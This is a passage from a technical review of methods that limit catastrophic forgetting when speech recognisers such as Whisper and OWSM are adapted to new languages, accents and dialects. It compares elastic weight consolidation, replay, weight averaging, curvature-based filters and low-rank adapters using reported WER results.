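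The strength of the penalty, λ, is the most likely cause of EWC's poor result, because neither handicap can account for it. When the model learned Kinyarwanda, the original languages were the only earlier task, so the penalty covered everything it needed to. Average WER was still 120.3% with EWC, compared with 107.9% for plain fine-tuning and 52.9% for replay. The choice of proxy data cannot be the main cause either. Della Libera and colleagues had trained the WavLM recogniser on the original languages, so its importance scores came from its actual training recordings, and EWC still did no better than plain fine-tuning. With a tuned λ, EWC did protect English and Spanish fairly well when Qian and colleagues added Irish.

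The Dutch study is fairer, because it used the same rule to set the EWC penalty and the weight of the replayed batches, without any old validation data. The steps were:

1. Train on the new task for five epochs without protection and note how far the token error rate falls.
2. Train for five epochs with a very large λ.
3. Accept this λ if the token error rate fell by at least 85% as much. Otherwise divide λ by ten and go back to step 2.

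Vander Eeckt and Van hamme applied the rule only at the first adaptation and then kept λ fixed. This is a problem for EWC because they add up the Fisher scores of all earlier tasks. In the single-weight formula, if every task contributes equal scores, a penalty that allows 85% of the possible gain at the first adaptation allows only 57% at the third. The five-epoch test may also be too short, because the penalty grows as the weights move and may not noticeably limit learning until later, and the final training could run for up to 230 epochs. Both effects would make EWC learn too little, as it did in their experiments.

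The diagonal approximation made only a small difference. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme also tested a version of EWC that accounts for interactions between weights. It lowered average WER from 28.3% to 27.7%, which was still worse than plain fine-tuning, and took up as much space as 32 models.

The best evidence that stored recordings themselves help comes from distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs. Distillation can use the same loss on new recordings or on stored old ones. In the Dutch study, average WER was 26.6% with new recordings and 25.0% with stored ones. The difference was far larger in the January 2026 experiment with five languages, where distillation gave 33.4% with recordings of the new language, worse than plain fine-tuning, and 22.6% with 200 stored utterances.

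Distillation can also beat EWC, without stored recordings. In both 2021 studies, imitating the old model's outputs on new recordings gave a lower average WER than penalising changes to its weights. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the weights being free to change as long as the outputs stay similar. Some of EWC's weakness may therefore come from restricting the weights rather than from lacking old data.

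Replay seems to work better than elastic weight consolidation for new languages, but how much better is uncertain. The gap of almost 50 points in CL-MASR is between replay with a large buffer and what was effectively plain fine-tuning. A better test would vary λ and the weight of the replayed data over wide ranges, and compare the two methods at settings where they have learned the new domain equally well.

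### Storage and computing costs

The table shows how much space EWC needs for its anchor weights and Fisher scores, at eight bytes per protected weight, and how much recorded speech would fit in that space.

| What EWC protects | Weights (millions) | Extra space for EWC | Speech that fits in the same space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low-rank adapter | 9.3 | 74 MB | 39 minutes |
| WavLM recogniser in CL-MASR | 367 | 2.9 GB | 25 hours |
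| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 12.4 GB | 108 hours |

Penalties therefore take less space than replay only when the model is small, contrary to common belief. The 18 hours of old speech that replay had built up by the end of CL-MASR would take about 2 gigabytes. EWC would take six times as much if applied to all of Whisper, and somewhat less in this experiment, where the encoder was frozen and needed no penalty. Chang and colleagues stored 50 megabytes of speech for a 406-megabyte model.

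For the 105-megabyte Dutch recogniser, EWC needed less storage than replay with 1,500 stored utterances. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme put EWC at 2.00 times the size of the model, counting the model and one set of scores. The anchor weights need no extra space because, between adaptations, they are the current model's weights. Replay needed 3.24 times the size of the model with 1,500 utterances, but only 1.72 times with a total of 500. With this smaller buffer and the reduced replay weight, average WER was 25.6%, no worse than with the larger buffer.

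Memory on the graphics card is often a tighter limit than disk space. Training all of Whisper large-v2 at 32 bits with Adam takes about 25 gigabytes for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's two running averages, before any audio is loaded. EWC would bring this to 37 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes on the cards Della Libera and colleagues had. Keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task would add another 12.4 gigabytes per additional task. Replay can leave its buffer on disk and load a few recordings at each step.

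Replay takes more computing time than EWC. If every step includes an old batch as large as the new one, training takes about twice as long, and in the first stage of CL-MASR the merged training set was about twice its normal size. EWC needs one pass over the old recordings to compute the scores, and after that only a multiplication and an addition or two per weight at each step. This is an advantage for a small adapter that a developer updates often, or for one on a device that may not keep recordings.

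## Averaging and filtering weight changes after fine-tuning

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and experience replay both restrain the model at every step of training. Other methods fine-tune the model on the new domain without this restraint and then set how much of the weight change to keep. The final weights are $\theta_{\text{old}}+M\Delta$, where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta$ is the change from fine-tuning. The methods differ in how they choose $M$. Weight averaging uses a single number for the whole model. Inverse-Hessian regularisation computes $M$ from the curvature of the old loss, which EWC also uses. Singular-value rehearsal learns thousands of small gates using a replay buffer.

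### Weight averaging

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, fine-tune the model on task $n$ and then take a weighted mean of the models before and after:

$$\theta_n=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{n-1}+\eta\,\hat\theta_n=\theta_{n-1}+\eta\,\Delta_n .$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the fine-tuned model and $\Delta_n$ is its change from $\theta_{n-1}$. The experiments used either $\eta=\tfrac12$ for every task or $\eta=1/n$, counting the initial training as task 1. With $\eta=1/n$, the update keeps half of the change from the second task and a fifth of the change from the fifth, so $\theta_n$ is the equally weighted mean of the initial model and all the fine-tuned models so far.

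With $\eta=\tfrac12$, the first model makes up only about 3% of the average after six tasks, and Vander Eeckt and Van hamme were surprised that the recogniser still performed well on its first accent. This may be because each round of fine-tuning starts from the previous average, so the original weights stay in full in the sum on the right-hand side of the formula and only the later changes shrink.

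A point between two solutions can serve both because, as with EWC, moving halfway gets three quarters of the gain for a quarter of the damage. This holds if each loss is quadratic and has its minimum at its own end of the line. Let $D$ be the rise in the old loss after the full change and $G$ the fall in the new loss. After a fraction $\eta$ of the change, the combined cost $\eta^2D+(1-\eta)^2G$ is smallest at

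$$\eta^{*}=\frac{G}{D+G}.$$

If all tasks have the same curvature, the total curvature of the $n-1$ earlier tasks is $n-1$ times that of the new one, so $D=(n-1)G$ and $\eta^{*}=1/n$. In the earlier example with three quadratic tasks, averaging with $1/n$ gives 0, then 0.5, and finally 1, the joint solution.

Vander Eeckt and Van hamme tested averaging on recognisers trained from scratch on Common Voice, with six English accents in one experiment and five languages in the other. Plain fine-tuning is again the baseline for forward transfer.

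| Method | Accents: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Forward transfer | Languages: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.3 | −2.5 | 0 | 34.7 | −22.2 | 0 |
| Replay, 2,000 utterances | 14.2 | −1.3 | +0.1 | 23.7 | −8.1 | −0.3 |
| Averaging, η = ½ | 13.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 21.8 | −4.8 | −1.2 |
| Averaging, η = 1/n | 13.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 20.3 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
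| Separate models | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging beat replay in both experiments without storing any recordings. However, the language experiment was easier than it looks because each language had its own decoder and output layers. Averaging therefore only had to combine changes to the shared encoder, and using the system required knowing the language of each input.

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found benefits in *Speech-FT*, where they fine-tuned HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0, to identify speakers. A phone recogniser built on the fine-tuned encoder had an error rate of 29.1%, up from 5.2% with the original. Keeping only a quarter of the weight change reduced the error rate to 6.9% and slightly improved speaker identification, from 87.8% to 88.8%. Interpolation can also lower accuracy on the new task. When they fine-tuned the encoder for emotion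 recognition, interpolation reduced accuracy on that task from 90.1% to 86.0%. They also report that interpolation works better than penalising distance from the pretrained weights during training. However, they train new output layers after merging, so the merged encoder only has to supply useful features, not transcribe speech by itself.

*Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (Carvalho, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) tests recognition more directly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Whisper large-v3 on each of ten European Portuguese domains, then averaged the weights of the ten copies with those of the original. Averaging reduced the word error rate on Portuguese from 15.6% to 11.3%, while joint fine-tuning on all ten domains reduced it to 8.5%. Across 21 languages, the average error rate fell from 12.1% to 11.7% after averaging but rose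 to 16.3% after joint fine-tuning. The more elaborate merging methods improved Portuguese recognition further, but most lost some accuracy on other languages. Carvalho and colleagues trained the separate copies for fewer epochs than in joint fine-tuning and at a fifth of the learning rate, which probably explains part of the retention.

### When averaging fails

Averaging can only produce models on the line between the two originals, and a good compromise may lie elsewhere. In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss was $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ and fine-tuning ended at $(0.1,\,0.1)$, with $D=0.505$ and $G=0.04$. The best average keeps 7% of the change and gets 14% of the gain. Averaging misses the much better solution at $(0,\,0.2)$ because it shrinks the harmful and harmless parts of the change equally.

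With the rule $\eta=1/n$, the model also learns less from each new task. Under the quadratic approximation, the fifth task gets 36% of its possible gain and the tenth gets 19%. This matters little for an accent the model can already partly transcribe, but much more for something it can't do at all, such as transcribing the hesitation markers that Whisper failed to learn with averaging in the first stage of Kordt and colleagues' study.

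Averaging fails more drastically when fine-tuning has moved the model so far that the quadratic approximation no longer holds. In *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts*, Plantinga, Yoo and Dhir (2023) averaged copies of Whisper small fine-tuned on earnings calls, African American English and dinner-party conversation. When the earnings-call copy had trained on the full 5,000 hours, the average had a WER close to 100%. When it had trained on a tenth of those hours, averaging worked well. WER on the harder audiobook test was 7.7%, compared with 7.6% for the original model and 11.1% for the earnings-call copy alone.

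Plantinga and colleagues suspect that the longer training took the model into a separate basin, a low-loss region with a ridge between it and the others. A quadratic loss has no such ridges, because the loss along a line between two points never exceeds the higher of the losses at those points. The usual explanation for why averaging works, which Vander Eeckt and Van hamme also cite, is that pretraining leaves the model in a wide, flat basin and fine-tuning stays inside it. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) notes that this is less clear when the models have learned different tasks. A developer can check for a ridge with little computation by measuring the loss at a few points on the line between two models' weights.

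### Inverse-Hessian regularisation

To leave the line, a method must shrink the change more in some directions than in others. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2026), in *Inverse-Hessian Regularization for Continual Learning in ASR*, fine-tune without restraint and then multiply each layer's change $\Delta W$ by the inverse of the old loss's Hessian $H$:

$$W_n=W_{n-1}+c\,H^{-1}\Delta W,\qquad c=\tau\,\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert H^{-1}\Delta W\rVert}.$$

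The factor $c$ rescales the change to $\tau$ times its original length, where $\tau$ is adjustable. *CGaLore* includes a short argument for using the inverse. Suppose a step $p$ should follow the new domain's descent direction $g$ as closely as possible while the estimated damage $\tfrac12p^{\top}Hp$ stays below a limit. At the best step, $g$ is proportional to $Hp$, so $p$ is proportional to $H^{-1}g$. This argument is about a single step, so applying it to the total change after fine-tuning is a further approximation.

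In the example with two weights, the correction divides the first change by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. Rescaling the result to the original length gives a change of about $(0.001,\,0.141)$, which achieves 92% of the gain on the new task and raises the old loss by 0.01. Scaling this change by $\tau=1.4$ solves the new task almost exactly and raises the old loss by 0.02.

The full Hessian is too large, so the method approximates it for each layer with two smaller matrices, called Kronecker factors. $Q$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together on old speech, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The correction is $S^{-1}\,\Delta W\,Q^{-1}$. The layer can freely change its response to input patterns that are rare in old speech. Unlike EWC's diagonal scores, the factors capture interactions between weights within a layer.

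EWC and the inverse-Hessian correction use curvature differently. Along a direction with old curvature $h$ and new curvature $b$, they keep these fractions of the change that free fine-tuning would make:

$$\text{EWC: }\ \frac{b}{b+\lambda h}\qquad\qquad\text{inverse Hessian: }\ \frac{c}{h}.$$

In steep directions, EWC and the inverse-Hessian correction both shrink the weight change roughly in proportion to $1/h$. In flat directions, EWC never goes beyond the new optimum, but the correction can move the weights further than fine-tuning did to compensate for the change it removed in other directions. The correction also ignores the new domain's curvature. EWC's penalty acts throughout training, so other weights can adapt to it, whereas the correction is applied once, without further training.

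Vander Eeckt and Van hamme argue that EWC has no good compromise when tasks need the same weights, and suggest that their correction gently rescales changes to those weights instead of blocking them. The formulas don't really support that contrast, since $c/h$ can be as small as EWC's fraction. More plausible advantages are that the correction allows extra movement in flat directions and that developers can adjust its strength without retraining. When the recogniser moved from American to British English, WER with the correction stayed low until $\tau$ exceeded 2.5. Without the correction, WER rose rapidly from $\tau=2$, most on American English.

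The method keeps factors only for the latest task, since adding up those of all earlier tasks gave the same average WER on accents (13.5%). Storage therefore stays constant as tasks are added, but it is large. For a feed-forward matrix of 256 by 2,048 weights, the two factors hold about eight times as many numbers as the matrix itself, whereas EWC's anchor weights and scores hold twice as many. For the weights outside the linear layers, about 9% of the total, the method uses plain averaging with a factor of $1/n$. Using a fixed factor of ½ for these weights instead raised forgetting on accents from 0.1 to 0.6 points.

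### Singular-value rehearsal

Singular-value rehearsal uses a few old recordings, instead of curvature, to find out which parts of a change do harm. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme introduced it in their January 2026 paper on replay. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune on the new domain, without the buffer.
2. Split each linear layer's change into rank-one parts by singular value decomposition, $\Delta W=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$. Each part responds to one input pattern $v_i$ by adding a multiple of one output pattern $u_i$.
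3. Give each part a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the layer becomes $W_{n-1}+\sum_i g_i s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$. Start with all gates nearly shut, which means starting from the old model.
4. Train only the gates for three epochs, on new recordings and the buffer together.
5. Average all remaining weights, half old and half new.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L_{\text{new}}+\frac{n-1}{2}\bigl(L_{\text{buffer}}+L_{\text{distil}}\bigr),$$

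where $L_{\text{distil}}$ makes the model match the old model's outputs on the buffer. A recogniser with 46.8 million weights has only about 44,000 gates. Plain replay can use every weight to memorise its buffer, but the gates can only accept or reject changes that fine-tuning has already proposed. When Vander Eeckt and Van hamme let the gates go outside the range from 0 to 1, forgetting after the first adaptation rose from 0.8 to 1.8 points, which they attribute to overfitting on the buffer.

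Nearly all gates ended close to fully open or fully shut. After the first change of accent, fewer than 3% lay between 0.05 and 0.95 in most layers, and at most about 13% did in the output layers. Averaging instead keeps half of every weight change. If each part acted alone, its best gate would be $G/(D+G)$, so extreme values suggest that most parts matter much more to one domain than to the other. Interactions between parts can also push the best value outside the permitted range, in which case the gate stops at the limit.

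The gates rejected more than half of the weight changes in the encoder and accepted most of those in the output layers. This fits the pair's earlier remark that the encoder forgets more within one language, but it seems to contradict the evidence that changes to the output layer are dangerous. However, the gates were trained with only one stored utterance per task, which contains few of the 5,000 output tokens. Damage to the other tokens would barely affect the buffer loss, so the gates' acceptance of these changes is weak evidence that they were safe.

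In an ablation on the fourth task of the microphone experiment, average WER was 8.8% with averaging at $1/n$, 8.6% with one learned number for the whole model, 7.9% with one gate per layer and 7.4% with a gate for every part. Using one gate per layer therefore gave more than half of the total improvement over averaging.

### Results on the same tasks

The two 2026 papers share the accent and microphone experiments, so their results are directly comparable. The WER on the last task measures how well the model could still learn under each method.

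| Method | Accents: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Last task, WER (%) | Microphones: average WER (%) | Backward transfer | Last task, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.1 | −3.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | −9.0 | 4.9 |
| Averaging, η = 1/n | 13.7 | −0.3 | 11.8 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 12.2 |
| Inverse-Hessian | 13.3 | −0.1 | 11.5 | 7.4 | −1.4 | 6.2 |
| Singular-value rehearsal, 1 utterance per task | 13.3 | −0.7 | 11.0 | 7.6 | −1.3 | 7.3 |
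| Replay, 1 utterance per task | 14.8 | −3.2 | 10.5 | 9.4 | −5.1 | 5.1 |
| Replay, 200 utterances | 14.5 | −2.9 | 10.5 | 6.4 | −1.1 | 5.4 |

With one stored utterance per task, singular-value rehearsal led to roughly a quarter as much forgetting as plain replay. On accents, it beat replay with 2,000 utterances, which had an average WER of 14.0%. On microphones, replay with 200 long utterances was clearly the best. All three methods reduced plasticity somewhat. Averaging reduced it by far the most, and its WER on the last microphone task was more than twice that of plain fine-tuning.

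Storing more old speech can make singular-value rehearsal worse. On accents, increasing the buffer from 20 to 200 utterances lowered the average gate for the fourth task from 0.38 to 0.32 and raised WER on that task from 17.5% to 18.3%. The buffer's weight of $(n-1)/2$ was apparently too high for the larger buffer. This weight needs tuning for the same reason as EWC's λ.

In the experiment with five languages, singular-value rehearsal had an average WER of 23.2% with one utterance per task and 22.9% with 20 utterances in total. Neither result was significantly better than the 23.2% from averaging. Rehearsal was significantly better only with 50 utterances, when its WER was 22.6%.

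*CGaLore* compares both filters on the pretrained OWSM model. In one experiment the model was adapted to two groups of non-native English speakers, and in the other to Netherlandic and then Belgian Dutch. German was one of three languages in the tests that the model had already learned.

| WER (%) | Non-native English, second group | Average over all tasks | Belgian Dutch | German after learning Dutch | Average over all tasks |
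|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7 | 12.2 | 37.9 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.3 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 57.3 | 28.9 |
| Inverse-Hessian | 7.9 | 9.4 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| Singular-value rehearsal, 50 utterances | 3.6 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 19.5 |
| *CGaLore* | 3.5 | 8.7 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

On the pretrained model, the inverse-Hessian correction preserved German recognition almost perfectly but achieved only about 60% of the possible improvement on the newest speech. Singular-value rehearsal achieved over 90% but doubled German WER. A larger $\tau$ or a heavier buffer weight might narrow the difference.

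*CGaLore* also compares using curvature during and after training. GaLore, its memory-saving base method, ended the Dutch sequence with an average WER of 28.9%. Guiding the updates with curvature during training lowered this to 17.7%, as did applying a partial inverse-Hessian correction after ordinary GaLore training. Doing both gave 16.9%, so using curvature at all mattered more than when it was used.

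*CGaLore* worked almost as well when it estimated the curvature from eight minutes of old speech per language as when it used 28 hours, and the developer can delete the recordings afterwards. It also reduced forgetting in languages that were not used for the estimate. After the first Dutch task, WER on Italian had risen by 10% of its original value instead of 56%, and on Swedish by 24% instead of 52%.

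None of these experiments includes EWC on the full model, so they don't show how much worse a well-tuned penalty would do than either filter. The results for both filters come from the two researchers who devised them, while several independent groups have tested averaging.

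## What low-rank adapters change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of a weight change before training begins, whereas averaging and filtering correct the change afterwards. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition to it:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}}\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d_{\text{in}}}.$$

A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights. At rank $r=20$, $B$ and $A$ have 15,360 numbers each, or 30,720 together, about 5% of the layer. Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. Adapters mainly save memory, because Adam stores two running averages for every number it trains.

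A low-rank adapter trains few numbers but can still change a layer a lot. The product $BA$ generally alters all 589,824 of the layer's weights. At rank 20, the adapter can change the layer's response to at most 20 independent input patterns, but it can change those responses by any amount. Forgetting depends on the size and direction of the change, which the rank does not determine.

### Separate and merged adapters

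A developer can keep a finished adapter separate from the model and switch it on only for the new domain. The original weights don't change, so performance on everything else stays exactly the same. Qian and colleagues mean this when they write that LoRA preserves Whisper's existing languages. Their Irish adapter trained 0.13% of the model's weights and gave a word error rate (WER) of 54.8%, against 43.7% for full fine-tuning. However, the system has to know which recordings are in Irish, which is easy if users choose their language in a menu but much harder for a call centre whose callers have many accents.

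Alternatively, the developer can merge the adapter by permanently adding $BA$ to $W_0$. Leaving the adapter on for all speech has the same effect, since $W_0x+BAx=(W_0+BA)x$. In both cases, speech from earlier tasks passes through the changed weights, so the model can forget those tasks.

Separate adapters can be used without a domain label. In *Using Adapters to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022) gave each of six English accents its own small modules in the encoder. The modules were short chains of extra layers rather than LoRA matrices, with about 204,000 weights per accent, or 0.43% of the model. With the shared weights frozen, forgetting was zero and the average WER was 14.2%, compared with 15.3% for plain fine-tuning and 13.1% for separate models. On new accents, however, WER was 1.3 points higher than under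 plain fine-tuning.

Training the shared weights as well, at a tenth of the usual learning rate, lowered the average to 13.5% with little forgetting. In the first adaptation of a Dutch experiment, backward transfer was 0.0 at the reduced rate and −2.7 at the usual one.

When the accent was unknown, the recogniser could transcribe each recording with all six sets of adapters and keep the most probable transcript. This gave an average WER of 13.3%, slightly better than using the correct label. Averaging the adapters into one set took no extra time and gave 13.8%. In the Dutch experiment, which had four tasks, keeping the most probable transcript gave 35.7% and averaging gave 36.4%, compared with 34.6% with the correct label. Choosing by probability may work less well for a new language, because Kwok and colleagues found that an adapted Whisper tends to pick the new language when uncertain.

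### Merged adapters on Dutch and Flemish

In June 2026, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme published the broadest comparison so far of adapters merged into a speech model. They used the 367-million-weight version of OWSM and two sequences of tasks. The first went from Netherlands Dutch to Belgian Dutch, and the second from Belgian Dutch to strongly dialectal Flemish. All methods adapted the same linear layers, which hold 244.8 million weights, and left the output layers frozen. LoRA at rank 20 trained 9.3 million parameters. Each method ran for 20 epochs, at a learning rate chosen for accuracy on the first new task.

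Their own method, CSSVD, applies a singular value decomposition to each weight matrix, as singular-value rehearsal does to the weight change. It freezes the 461 parts with the largest singular values and lets the 307 weakest exchange their input and output patterns:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{strong}}+U\Sigma\,G\,V^{\top},\qquad G=I-2K,\quad K^{\top}=-K .$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the weak parts, and only $K$ is trainable. For small $K$, the matrix $G$ is close to a rotation. From the second new task onwards, CSSVD also averages the weights from before training with those from after.

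In the table, "old languages" is the mean WER on English, German and Spanish after both adaptations.

| Method | Old languages, WER (%) | Belgian Dutch, WER (%) | Backward transfer | Old languages after dialect, WER (%) | Flemish dialect, WER (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0 | 37.9 | – | 12.0 | 86.0 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.4 | 13.6 | −18.2 | 60.3 | 29.7 | −41.0 |
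| LoRA | 58.2 | 14.7 | −35.7 | 96.2 | 29.9 | −72.5 |
| LoRA with EWC | 36.1 | 17.0 | −18.6 | 44.5 | 43.7 | −26.1 |
| BiLoRA | 24.0 | 16.0 | −9.7 | 46.4 | 35.9 | −30.4 |
| LoRA with averaging | 17.4 | 19.0 | −3.6 | 18.5 | 57.1 | −4.8 |
| CSSVD | 14.2 | 20.4 | −1.9 | 14.5 | 59.2 | −2.2 |

LoRA learned the new speech almost as well as full fine-tuning but forgot roughly twice as much. After adaptation to the dialect, the LoRA model could hardly transcribe any of the three old languages. Simple averaging, which kept half of the first adapter's change and a third of the second's, prevented about 90% of this forgetting.

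CSSVD had the lowest average WER over all five tasks in both sequences, at 18.3% and 24.8%, compared with 19.6% and 26.6% for LoRA with averaging. But three of the five tasks are old languages, so the average favors methods that retain them. On the dialect, CSSVD achieved only about 48% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and its WER of 59% leaves the transcripts of little use.

All the adapter methods trained about nine million parameters, yet their backward transfer in the first sequence ranged from −1.9 to −39.6. MiLoRA did worst. It starts its two matrices from the weakest singular directions but then lets them change freely. SSVD, which rotates and rescales the strongest directions, scored −36.4. CSSVD without the averaging step scored −3.3, so the choice of weak directions accounts for most of its improvement over SSVD.

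The form of the change mattered too. OPLoRA keeps a LoRA update out of the strongest directions. Even when it excluded the 461 strongest, leaving about the same space as CSSVD, its backward transfer was −20.2. A likely reason is that CSSVD multiplies every change by the small singular values in $\Sigma$. If $G$ were an exact rotation, the change could be at most twice the largest of these values, whereas an OPLoRA update has no such limit.

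### Why LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning

These results contradict a common belief that LoRA forgets less, which comes largely from experiments with text models. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) adapted the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model to programming and mathematics. After training on programming questions, the model averaged 0.414 on three tests of common sense and science with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA at this rank also learned less programming, but at rank 256 it learned as much as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. For mathematics, the advantage almost disappeared, with scores after 16 epochs of 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 for full fine-tuning.

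The distance between domains affects how much LoRA forgets, but does not explain why LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on speech. *CGaLore* repeats the comparison on OWSM with recordings of non-native English, which is much closer to the old speech than Dutch is. LoRA's backward transfer was −11.9, against −4.4 for full fine-tuning. There was less forgetting than with Dutch, but the relative gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was even larger.

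Training length is not a convincing explanation either. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tends to grow with longer training, but some of their runs lasted 16 epochs, close to the 20 on OWSM.

Merging one adapter after another is a stronger candidate. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a text model, on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter after each. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after a single task, but over the sequence it forgot the earlier tasks faster at every rank they tried. Merging does not change what the current model computes, but each new adapter then adds its changes on top of all the earlier ones.

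Shuttleworth and colleagues trace the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong singular directions of the adapted matrix that resemble none of the original ones. LoRA created many of them, while full fine-tuning created almost none and mostly adjusted existing directions. To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

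Repeated merging can't fully explain this reversal in speech models, because it also happened after a single adaptation when Xiao and colleagues trained adapters in Whisper's encoder on Lelepa.

A high learning rate can also make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning after a single task. This happened at the highest rates in a series of runs on RoBERTa, where higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. The number of intruder dimensions showed no clear relation to accuracy on the new task, so choosing the learning rate by validation accuracy on that task, as Vander Eeckt and Van hamme did, does not protect against a harmful value. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024), a theoretical study of a simplified model of attention, finds signs of an abrupt transition to forgetting as the norm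 of the LoRA update grows.

GaLore saves memory like LoRA but can build up a full-rank change over many steps. On the same Dutch sequence, its backward transfer was −17.2, close to the −18.2 of full fine-tuning and far from LoRA's −35.7. On non-native English, the figures were −4.7 for GaLore, −4.4 for full fine-tuning and −11.9 for LoRA. This suggests that the low-rank form of the update, or the learning rate that came with it, caused LoRA's extra forgetting. Separating the two would require testing each method at a range of learning rates and comparing them at equal WER on the new speech. Counting intruder dimensions at the same time would take little compute, since it needs only the old and new weights.

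Differences in the tests may also explain part of the contrast with text models. The text experiments on Llama 2 measured forgetting with multiple-choice questions, where a damaged model can still pick the right answer. A speech recogniser has to produce every word itself, so one that starts writing Dutch when it hears German will get almost everything wrong.

### The effect of rank

The evidence is mixed on whether lowering the rank is a simple way to protect old abilities. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks both learned more and forgot more. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, found the same on images. They split 200 classes of objects, drawn in various artistic styles, into ten tasks and merged the adapter after each one. In the table, stability is 100% minus the average relative drop from each earlier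 task's best accuracy. Plasticity is accuracy on each task just after learning it, relative to a rank-10 model trained on that task alone, so it can exceed 100%.

| Rank | LoRA: final accuracy (%) | Stability (%) | Plasticity (%) | LoRA with EWC: final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4 | 82.0 | 96.8 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 99.9 | 72.9 |
| 16 | 66.1 | 74.2 | 101.4 | 72.1 |

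Without a penalty, rank 1 gave the best final accuracy because it forgot least. With the elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty, rank 1 was the worst, and ranks 4 to 16 were within a point of each other. When a penalty already protects the old tasks, a very low rank mainly limits how much the model can learn from new ones.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found the opposite for plain LoRA over a sequence of tasks, where the lowest ranks led to the most forgetting. They retrained the final classification layer for each task before testing it, so they measured whether the model's internal features were still useful. Zheng and colleagues tested the model without this retraining. Studies of rank can also disagree because they scale their adapters differently. Many programs multiply $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. In the text experiments, a fixed $\alpha$ of 8 gave more intruder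 dimensions and more forgetting than $\alpha=2r$, with equal accuracy on the new task.

There is even less evidence for speech. Qian and colleagues saw negligible differences between rank 8 and other ranks when adding languages to Whisper, but they kept the adapters separate, so their result covers only how well the model learned the new language. The OWSM experiments used rank 20 throughout. A developer who merges adapters would have to test several ranks on the old speech.

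### Why EWC should penalise the product

The simplest way to apply EWC to an adapter is to compute a Fisher score for every number in $B$ and $A$ and penalise changes to each one. But the model depends on $B$ and $A$ only through their product. Doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ therefore leaves the model unchanged, even though the penalty counts this as a large change.

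Such a penalty can also understate how much an update raises the old loss. For a single weight change $w=ba$, with $b=a=1$ at the anchor and an old loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, the curvature is 1 for each factor, so penalizing the factors separately gives $\tfrac12(\Delta b^2+\Delta a^2)$.

- If $b$ rises by 0.1 and $a$ falls by 0.1, the product is 0.99. The old loss rises by only 0.00005, but the penalty is 0.01.
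- If both rise by 0.1, the product is 1.21. The old loss rises by 0.022, but the penalty is again 0.01.

Starting $B$ at zero causes another problem. By the chain rule, the gradient for $A$ is $B^{\top}$ times the gradient for the full weight matrix, so it is zero on every recording, and so is every Fisher score in $A$. EWC therefore penalises changes to $B$ but not to $A$. In the one-weight example, now with $b=0$ and $a=1$ at the start and an old loss of $\tfrac12w^2$, moving to $b=0.1$ and $a=3$ changes the weight by 0.3. This raises the old loss by 0.045, nine times the penalty of 0.005.

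The separate penalty can still be useful if $A$ stays near its starting values. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, used it with scores from the start of training, when $B$ was zero and half of the penalty was therefore missing. They trained a three-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics and estimated the scores from one small batch of each of three general tests. Average accuracy on those tests was 64.9%, compared with 60.9% for plain LoRA. Accuracy on mathematics was 24.0%, compared with 24.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. The scores helped, because an equal penalty on every number preserved slightly more accuracy on the general tests, 65.7%, but reduced mathematics to 18.4%.

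Zheng and colleagues avoid both problems by penalising the product itself. Their method, EWC-LoRA, uses the loss

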